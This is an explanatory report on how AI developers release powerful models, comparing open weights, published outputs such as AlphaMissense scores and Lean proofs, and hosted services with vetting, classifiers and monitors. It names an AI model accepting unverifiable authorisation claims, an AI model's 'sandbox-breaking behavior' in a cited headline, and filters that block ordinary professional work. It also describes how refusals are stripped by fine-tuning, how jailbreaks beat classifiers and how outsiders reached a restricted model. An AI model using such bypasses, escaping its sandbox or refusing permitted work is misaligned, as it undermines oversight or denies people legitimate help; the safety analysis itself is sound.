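A developer that wants to publish its weights can try to build safeguards into the model itself. The usual method is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but malicious fine-tuning easily removed the refusals from gpt-oss. Refusal training mostly changes which requests a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place, so someone else can still extract it.

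Filtering the training data goes further, because a model can't output information it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models learned much less about biological threats and did about as well as unfiltered ones on everything else. The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the models on biothreat-related text, using up to 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after the main training.

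The protection has a large gap, because a filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Such a model is a poor source of dangerous facts but may still be a capable assistant to someone who has found them elsewhere. This is one reason to let a model browse the web during biology tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed.

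Cyber abilities are probably harder to filter than biological knowledge. A model that programs well and understands why software fails already has many of the skills needed to attack software, and a developer can't remove those skills without spoiling the product. Tencent and Moonshot's models reportedly became better at defence while losing offensive ability, which suggests that the two can be partly separated. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no current method could eliminate the risk.

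A third approach is to try to make the finished weights resist retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an attacker's fine-tuning while training the model and adjusted the weights until the simulated attacks stopped working. Their models withstood hundreds of steps of further training. But Qi and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), found that small changes to the attack could defeat this defence and others like it. An attacker who has the weights has unlimited time to look for an attack that the developer didn't think to train against.

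Safeguards can also fail when nobody attacks them. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes weakened its safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. DeepSeek's preference for safeguards that still work after release is therefore hard to satisfy, and data filtering is the most durable option so far.

### The case for release and the case against it

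The gpt-oss study is good evidence for releasing some models. Experts with every advantage tried to make the model dangerous, failed to bring it up to the level of o3, and found that public models were already nearly as capable as the gpt-oss model. Withholding those weights would have been a substantial loss to the people who wanted to use them and would have hindered attackers very little. Because the lag is short, the stakes of many such decisions are modest. People also misuse hosted models. If the hosted service in the example did 2 units of harm a month instead of 0.5, withholding the weights for four months would avoid 4 units of harm instead of 10.

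Public weights also bring benefits that a hosted service can't easily match. DeepSeek's policy lists faster research, outside scrutiny of how models behave, and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own machines. It also says that defenders can adapt an open model to their needs and that society depends less on any one provider. A hospital that may not send patient records to another company can run a downloaded model, and researchers who study tampering need weights they can modify. As indirect evidence of economic benefits, *Beyond the Binary* reports nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year before, and an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. It says that direct evidence on advanced open-weight models is limited, and that as of July 2025 nobody had seen widespread catastrophic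 misuse of them.

*Beyond the Binary* counters that the absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence of safety while abilities are still growing, and that less serious misuse is already happening. Ding and Anderson report that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers choose open-weight models when they can get them, but it doesn't settle the question of marginal risk, since the hackers might have managed with another model.

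The stronger argument against release is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. A developer that wrongly withholds a model loses a few months of benefit and can publish the weights as soon as it discovers the error, but one that wrongly publishes them cannot take them back. Suppose a developer thinks a release will probably do 3 units of harm a month but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is 30. The expected harm is then 5.7 units a month, nearly double the likely figure, and waiting to find out which number is right may be worth more than the benefits lost in the meantime. This argument is strongest for a model that leads its field in a dangerous area, because there are no comparable public weights to limit the damage or to learn from.

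Advocates of release can fairly answer that uncertainty never disappears, so waiting for certainty would keep every model closed. They can also say that one company's restraint achieves little if a less careful company publishes an equivalent model the next month. *Beyond the Binary* describes this situation, in which the lack of a common standard lets one company publish with minimal checks what another considers too dangerous to release.

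On this evidence, a developer can defend releasing the weights if the model stays below a fixed danger threshold after serious attempts to make it dangerous, and adds little to what is already public. If the model exceeds the threshold and no comparable weights are public, a short expected lag before others publish them is a poor reason to release, because the developer would be the one ending that lag. The difficult cases are models that pass the danger tests but are clearly ahead of public weights. A developer can first offer such a model as a hosted service, watch what people try to do with it, and publish the weights once the test results have held up or others have released comparable weights. At the lags Epoch measured in 2025, the public would wait about three months for the weights.

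## Publishing chosen outputs and keeping the model

A developer that decides against releasing the weights can publish chosen outputs without running a service. Safety then depends on choosing the outputs well. The drawback is that users get only the answers the developer thought to produce.

### AlphaMissense and its 71 million answers

Google DeepMind took this approach in September 2023 with AlphaMissense, a model that predicts whether a missense variant is likely to cause disease. A missense variant is a one-letter change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Some cause illnesses such as cystic fibrosis, but most do little or nothing, and the average person carries more than 9,000. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), human experts had classified only about 0.1% of the 71 million possible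 missense variants.

DeepMind made the model by fine-tuning AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, on data about which variants occur in humans and related primates. In training, DeepMind treated common variants as harmless and variants that nobody had observed as harmful. The model gives each variant a score between 0 and 1, a rough estimate of how likely it is to cause disease. DeepMind chose cut-offs that gave 90% precision on a database of known disease variants. With those cut-offs, the model labelled 57% of the 71 million variants as likely benign and 32% as likely pathogenic, and left 11% uncertain.

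DeepMind published all the scores and the model's code but withheld the weights. According to its code page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaMissense*, the code without the weights serves as a reference and can't be used to make new predictions. The scientific paper, as quoted in the science magazine Undark, says the weights were withheld to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Undark also reports, citing *MIT Technology Review*, that DeepMind's responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert had assessed the decision.

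That phrase doesn't name the applications, but the most likely concern is use on other species. The published code accepts any protein sequence, so someone with the weights could run the model on proteins from a virus or a bacterium. Predictions of which changes a protein tolerates might help a person who wants to alter a pathogen. The model also couldn't refuse such a request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models can't recognize a user's intent, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model.

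It is uncertain how much danger DeepMind averted. It trained AlphaMissense on human and primate variants, so the scores might mean little for a virus. But few developers in the field take any precaution. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of biological models that aren't large language models.

### Why a table could replace the model

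Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so each position has 19 possible replacements. Besides the 71 million variants, DeepMind published scores for all 216 million single replacements in more than 19,000 human proteins. That works out at about 11.4 million positions, or roughly 600 per protein. (The 71 million are the replacements that a change to a single DNA letter can cause.) For a protein with $L$ positions, the number of ways to change exactly $k$ of them is

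$$N_k = \binom{L}{k} \times 19^k$$

An average protein, with $L = 600$, has 11,400 possible single changes, about 65 million pairs of changes and about 246 billion triples. A table of its pairs would be almost as long as DeepMind's whole catalogue of missense variants. A table of single changes was enough because geneticists often ask about one change at a time, in one species whose proteins they already know.

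A published set of outputs doesn't cover every question. Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor*, argue that nobody can list every larger genetic change in advance, so users need to be able to run the method themselves. They also want developers to release trained weights because training involves chance, so running the same code again won't produce quite the same model.

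*HapScoreDB*, a database of protein variants that people inherit together, had to rely on AlphaMissense's published scores because the model's weights were not available. It excluded proteins with inserted or deleted amino acids from this scoring. Where a protein had several missense variants, it converted each published score $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and calculated both the average and the sum. For two variants scoring 0.8 and 0.6, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.71 and the sum to 0.86. Neither calculation accounts for whether the two changes make each other worse or cancel out. With the weights, *HapScoreDB* could have scored one change in a sequence that already contained the other.

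Outsiders could still find mistakes in the published predictions. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* compared the predictions for 37 variants of one gene, IRF6, with the results of experiments in zebrafish. AlphaMissense had labelled 34 of them pathogenic, including 15 of the 18 that turned out to be harmless. This is weak evidence about the other 19,000 proteins, and DeepMind reports that Genomics England found the predictions accurate and consistent when it checked them against its own data. But the people who discovered the problem with IRF6 couldn't run the model to look for the cause, let alone retrain it.

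Livesey and colleagues object to the labels too. "Likely pathogenic" already has a strict clinical meaning, and a patient could mistake DeepMind's label for a diagnosis.

Most users can tolerate these losses. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB* describes how the scores became part of four databases that biologists already use. In March 2024 DeepMind also lifted its ban on commercial use of the predictions.

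### Whether anyone has rebuilt it

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted biological tools from published papers, documentation and open software. AlphaMissense looks easy to approximate this way because DeepMind published much of what someone would need to rebuild it: the architecture, the training objective, the data-preparation code and 216 million predictions.

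Even so, no retrained copy seems to have been widely used in the three years since. One explanation is that people who wanted such a model already had others. *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model* used ESM1b, whose weights Meta had published, to score about 450 million human variants, including those in alternative forms of the same protein. The method also handles some insertions and deletions. Livesey and colleagues note that predictors of this general type can work on any species, the use DeepMind probably wanted to prevent. More recently, *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* claimed state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks after training ESM models on one another's most confident predictions.

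Researchers have also built on DeepMind's outputs directly. *AnnotateMissense* (2026) uses AlphaMissense scores among the inputs to a newer predictor. *AlphaFold Distillation for Protein Design* (2022) used 907,578 structures from AlphaFold's public database to train a model that estimates AlphaFold's confidence in a protein's structure from the protein's sequence alone. The researchers reproduced only a limited part of AlphaFold's ability, but they did so from published results.

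DeepMind's restriction therefore probably added only modest protection. It also did little to hinder beneficial work, because most people who had a good use for the model could use the table instead.

### DeepMind's other biology models

DeepMind at first published only outputs from AlphaFold 2, releasing predicted structures of proteins from the COVID-19 virus in 2020. It later released the model's weights and a database of 200 million predicted structures.

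DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 as a web server. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that the company wanted to balance research access against commercial interests, since its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. The decision had little to do with safety. The server didn't let users predict how proteins behave in the presence of potential drugs. Scientists complained that they couldn't reproduce the published results, and DeepMind later released the code for non-commercial use.

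DeepMind could not have published a table of AlphaGenome's predictions for every possible input. The model reads stretches of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts, among other things, how active the genes in them will be, and there are $4^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sequences of that length. In June 2025, DeepMind offered the model through an API (Avsec and Latysheva, *AlphaGenome*, 2025). By the following January, more than 3,000 scientists had used it and it was handling about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). DeepMind released the model itself seven months after the API. To download it from Hugging Face, a user logs in and accepts non-commercial terms. The site processes the request immediately, so this step hardly screens anyone.

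Of these models, only AlphaMissense has stayed at published outputs, and its users had the narrowest set of questions.

### OpenAI's proofs and what Lean checks

OpenAI's mathematical results are a very different kind of output. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented on the announcement under the same title on 1 August 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about a month later, so for those weeks mathematicians had the proofs without the model.

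OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean. OpenAI said it wanted to give scientists tools that speed up discovery and to have mathematicians examine the results and build on them. It also said that it tests models on open problems during development. The case shows that the policy can work for mathematics, but it does not show that OpenAI adopted the policy as a precaution, because OpenAI gave no safety reason for publishing the proofs before the model.

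Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps, definitions or axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, the final statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, no matter who wrote the proof. A mathematician can repeat the check on an ordinary computer without trusting OpenAI or having access to Astra. AlphaMissense's predictions are much harder for users to check, because confirming a single one can take months in a laboratory.

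The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the English headline. For example, Lean's counting numbers start at 0, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. A careless translation of a theorem may therefore produce a valid proof of a different theorem. So a specialist has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The specialist also has to look for extra axioms, because a file that adds its own conclusion as an axiom will pass. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, or whether the accompanying manuscript explains it correctly.

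A set of correct proofs also does not measure the model's ability. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its existing Sol model, and Willison took this to mean $2,000 per solution. He pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, and he wanted to see the prompts. The published proofs would look the same whether the model had solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of a thousand, though the first result would show a far more capable model.

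In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Lean also can't show whether a result is safe to publish. One of the ten August results concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that cryptographers use to build codes. The closest vector problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given point. Astra proved that even a fairly rough approximation is hard to find in the worst cases, which doesn't help an attacker. A proof that some lattice problem is easier than cryptographers had believed could be very useful to an attacker, and the kernel would also accept it.

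### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In the same year, Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, produced results of that more worrying kind about post-quantum cryptography, which aims to keep data safe from future quantum computers. Many post-quantum methods depend on lattice problems being hard to solve.

The first target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) that the US standards agency NIST was considering. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours of work, although HAWK had survived two years of expert review. A human researcher worked with the model, according to CyberScoop, and users would have to double the size of HAWK's keys to restore its strength, which would remove much of its appeal. Anthropic also announced a result on weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. The OECD's *Anthropic's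 Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) recorded no compromised production systems.

The second lattice result, in November, concerned encryption that uses module lattices, a particular family of these grids. Anthropic handled the two disclosures differently.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic, with the attack on HAWK | HAWK's designers |
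| 28 July | Anthropic, on a date coordinated with the designers | The public; the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later |
| Mid-November | Participants at an invitation-only meeting at MIT, with the module-lattice result | Invited cryptographers |
| Late November | Unnamed people, through leaks and rumours | Social media, then the press |
| 30 November | Anthropic, in a paper | The public |

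The newsletter Qtonic Quantum, which gives the June date and the 17 hours, stresses that HAWK's designers had weeks to check the mathematics before the public heard of it.

The November disclosure was messier. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* describes the MIT meeting and the leaks that followed. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, rumours grew into a claim that AI had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk repeated a version of the claim and that nearly two dozen cryptographers set up a group to respond to possible breaks. Anthropic's shares rose about 15%.

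The result affected lattice-based encryption only in theory. Three independent researchers told NPR that the attack needs a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A fairly simple change could protect closely related lattice methods, and RSA was unaffected. At the start of December, the cryptographers' group was advising people to combine schemes based on different kinds of mathematics and to design systems that can quickly replace a broken scheme.

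If the attack had been practical, keeping Claude's weights secret would have protected nobody, because an attacker would have needed only the paper. Keeping the paper secret would also have given limited protection, because other companies' models might find the same weakness.

Suppose a break is real and, to use invented numbers, someone else will find it in 6 months. If only a few organisations know about it, repairing the world's systems will take 18 months, which leaves attackers 12 months to exploit it. A public warning without details might cut the repair time to 9 months, but it would also help rivals find the weakness in 4 months. The dangerous period would then be 5 months. If organisations responded more slowly to the warning, or if it made rediscovery much easier, staying silent could be better.

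There is also a good argument for publishing attacks that aren't yet practical. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make it more trustworthy. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme while it was still a candidate for standardization.

### Five checks before publishing

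A developer considering this policy can work through these questions in order.

1. Can it list the questions in advance? If it can, as with single changes to human proteins, a table may serve nearly everyone. If users need to bring their own data, as with AlphaGenome, the real choice is between a hosted service and the weights.
2. Can outsiders check the answers without the model? A Lean proof is the best case, and a laboratory test is slower but still independent. The developer should publish its failures as well as its successes, and label answers that nobody has checked.
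3. What could a hostile reader do with one item, assuming it is correct? Someone who knows the field and didn't produce the result should answer this. If a single item could defeat a defence that many people rely on, the developer should treat it as a security vulnerability, however harmless the rest of the collection is.
4. What could that reader do with the whole set? If each of 722 manuscripts had a 1% chance of containing something dangerous that reviewers had missed, about seven would contain it. A large set of predictions can also help someone train a substitute for the model. The developer can publish fewer answers or coarser ones, such as AlphaMissense's labels without its scores, though that would have made the *HapScoreDB* calculation impossible.
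5. Who should hear first? For a weakness, the people who can repair it come first, then a few independent reviewers, then the public on an agreed date. The developer should also have a statement ready in case of a leak, saying which systems are not affected. In November, an early sentence about RSA might have stopped the worst of the rumours.

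## Running a service that checks users and outputs

A published table of answers can't help a company that wants a model to find flaws in its own software, because nobody outside the company has the code. If the model's weights are also too dangerous to release, the model's developer can offer hosted access instead. Safety then depends on which users the developer admits and which answers it lets through.

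### From sign-up to suspension

A hosted service with a full set of controls has six steps.

| Step | Type of control | What the developer learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and eligibility | Access gate | Who the user is and what they say they need | What they will ask, and who else might use the account |
| Request check | Output gate | What the user is asking | Why the user is asking |
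| The model's own refusals | Output gate, trained into the weights | Whether the model will answer this request | Whether the user's claims, such as owning a system, are true |
| Output check | Output gate | What the answer contains | What the user will do with it |
| Logging | Neither, but it informs both gates | What an account has asked over days or weeks | What the same person asked from other accounts |
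| Withdrawal of access | Access gate | Nothing new | What the user has already saved |

The request check runs before the model produces any output. It is still part of the output gate because it determines what happens to one answer and does not affect the user's account.

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, shows how much a provider can require of users before granting access. It has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks, such as penetration testing, in which a company has someone break into its systems to find weaknesses. Under the rules that OpenAI had published by November 2026, an individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. The account then no longer accepts a password, so an intruder can't get in with a stolen one. OpenAI also weighs the intended use, the risk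 and whether the applicant can help to improve security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Only organisations can apply for Red, and members of neither tier may build the access into products for their own customers.

An approved company's requests still get the ordinary safeguards by default. To loosen them, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user also has to switch it on before making a request.

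Most developers check requests with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Shevlane compares such controls to those of laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen for customers who want to make a biological weapon. A classifier has less information than a laboratory that knows its customer's name and address. A request for proof that a software flaw is exploitable may be worded identically whether it comes from the company that owns the software or from a thief.

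Requests that pass the checks go to the model, which may still refuse them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. A model also cannot check what users say about themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that they accept unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

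The output check can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. For an agent, the check has to cover actions as well as text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring for all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at a "significant compute cost". If the monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action, but a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that has no obvious connection to security.

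Logs help with attacks that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's platform, and says it won't use the data for training. Some customers would rather leave no record. Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it was addressing complaints, including ones about data retention, price and the safeguards themselves.

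Users can lose access to a hosted model abruptly. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide in June 2026 after an order from the US government, and restored Fable on 1 July. The shutdown cut off all customers, including honest ones, and a business that depends on a hosted model has to plan for such interruptions.

### Mythos, Fable and Astra

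Anthropic and OpenAI combined the two gates in different ways during 2026, and both changed the mixture as they went.

| Service | Start | Who may use it | Treatment of cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Available for defensive security work |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | The general public | Users can look for flaws in source code; the service blocks riskier work |
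| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Vetted individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks than Fable |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 3 September 2026 | The general public | Help with secure coding and repairs; refusal of advanced requests |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Red | September 2026, for a few testers | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals, for authorised testing |

Anthropic relied mainly on the access gate for Mythos Preview. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Mythos Preview itself was still not on general release.

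Choosing the users lets defenders work with the model at close to full strength, but this protection fails if a user is dishonest or an outsider gains access. A group on the chat service Discord reportedly reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. The risk grows with the number of organisations given access. If each organisation independently had a 0.1% chance per year of a serious leak or a dishonest employee with access, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000.

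In June Anthropic began selling one model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was at first for the Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that seems to be part of a distillation attempt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the service tells the user. Anthropic said it split the model because the same answer can be useful to a professional and dangerous in the hands of a criminal. It admitted that it had made the filters broader than it wanted so that it could release the model sooner.

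The September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights and differ only in the checks around them. So a thief who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model, and Anthropic can move a customer from one to the other without training anything.

Access to Mythos then widened quickly, from a group Anthropic had hand-picked in April to a scheme that took applications in October. At launch, tbreak reported, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating any expansion with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the larger scheme, which opened on 6 October with three tiers of access for security professionals. Later that month Interact Software, which makes company intranets, announced that it had joined in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program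 to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026). Its tier, Defense Access, covers jobs such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. By the end of November, verified public-sector teams in the United States could use the next version, Mythos 5.2, through a government cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

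Anthropic also gives business customers indirect access to Mythos through Claude Security. This product uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it, vetted or not. Customers can't ask the model open questions, so there is much less for a filter to catch. This makes Claude Security the closest of the services here to publishing chosen outputs.

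OpenAI released Astra broadly even though the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, but limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies.

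OpenAI planned to extend those functions to Daybreak Blue next. More than two months later, Blue members still had only the standard version of Astra, and OpenAI said it was still working on the extension. The same level of vetting also entitled Blue members to less as Sol, OpenAI's lighter model, became more capable. They get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol.

Complaints from defenders explain why neither company refuses risky requests from everybody. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. But safeguards still hinder legitimate work. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November with stricter default limits, it acknowledged that the new models were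 less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

### How a classifier learns what to block

Among these services, Anthropic has published the most detailed account of an output gate. Its researchers wrote a "constitution" listing the kinds of content that are harmful and the kinds that are allowed. They used it to generate many artificial requests and answers, and trained classifiers on these to tell harmful content from allowed content, adding many harmless examples to keep false alarms down. One advantage of this method, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is that the developer can respond to a new threat by revising the constitution and generating new training data.

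The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for outputs. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both figures without making the system easier to fool.

Their first change was to judge each answer together with the request that produced it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. This "exchange classifier" was harder to get around but used about 50% more compute than the older pair. They then put a less compute-intensive filter in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. This filter can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

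In the final version the cheap filter is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers at each of its layers, and the probe adds these up with learned weightings to get a score for harm. The model has already done most of the work. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe needs about

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

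calculations for each word fragment. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe raised a problem, because each example had a single label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and a probe trained in the ordinary way would learn to be suspicious of those too. The researchers gave most weight to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm, and averaged its scores over 16 fragments at a time so that one odd word wouldn't set it off. When the probe does flag an exchange, a separate classifier scores it as well, and the system combines the two:

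$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining them works better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes.

To test each version, the researchers paid people to attack it. The attackers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to most of them. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer did. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

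| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Cost of filtering (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

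The saving in cost is the clearest result. If the older pair added 23% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 system did, the final version adds less than 1%. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a developer to leave out a filter like this.

The gain in security is less certain. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three to four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The versions also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between rounds. No attacker in the final round got past the filters on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. However, experts outside the paid programme did so against the two-stage version after substantial effort.

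The paper contrasts the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but its own rebuilt copy of the older pair refused only 0.073%. The final version refused slightly more real traffic than the two versions before it. Its figure comes from a month-long trial in which the researchers ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what it would have refused. Nobody reported how many of those refusals were mistakes, but most probably were, since very few people ask a chatbot about nuclear weapons with bad intent.

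These low rates also come from filters on a narrow subject. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry as well, and they were triggered in just under 5% of sessions. A session contains many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a filter that covers ordinary professional work will clearly interrupt far more people.

Attackers have bypassed every generation of filters so far, and a theoretical paper from 2025 argues that no efficient filter can catch certain harmful requests. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It says it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. The need to detect them is another reason to keep logs.

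### Ten million requests a day

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Of the 100 harmful requests, it flags 95. It also flags about 50,000 of the others. If $b$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags, then the chance that a flagged request is harmful is

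$$\frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.005 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 1 in 530. At five minutes each, people would need about 4,200 hours to review one day's flags, which is a full day's work for more than 500 reviewers. They would never see the five harmful requests that the classifier missed.

Reducing false alarms helps the reviewers much more than catching a few more attackers does. If the classifier flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate at which Anthropic's final version refused real traffic, it would produce about 5,100 flags a day. About 53 people could review them, and 1 in 54 flagged requests would be harmful. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would flag only four more harmful requests a day, though those four could matter a great deal if one was about a weapon.

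A service of this size therefore has to let software block requests immediately and save its reviewers for appeals, suspicious accounts and new kinds of attack. The 50,000 people wrongly flagged each day have their requests blocked too. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, reduces the harm because most of these people still get a usable answer.

People can't approve every output here. At five minutes each, 10 million answers a day would take more than 100,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Ten reviewers could approve 960 such answers a day, or 40 that needed two hours each. Human approval is feasible for a service that produces up to about a thousand short answers a day, or a few dozen that need an expert, if users can wait. It could work for a laboratory that releases a weekly batch of protein designs, but not for a public chatbot. For an agent that takes hundreds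 of actions an hour, it could work only if people approved just the few actions that are hard to undo.

### Matching the gate to the risk

An output gate works best on material that almost no honest user needs, such as instructions for making a known chemical weapon. The developer can block it for everyone, and the few false alarms do little damage. False alarms do more damage when the developer can't limit the block to such material. Anthropic used to block only a small set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5 it was no longer sure that this was enough, so it diverted most questions about biology and chemistry.

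Anthropic has been narrowing the filters since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene in 85% fewer medical and biology questions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 then cut biology blocks by about another 40% and cybersecurity blocks by about 60%. If both reports measure the same thing, only about 9% of the original biology interventions remain. If the latest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, as Anthropic says, most of what Fable 5 blocked in biology was harmless.

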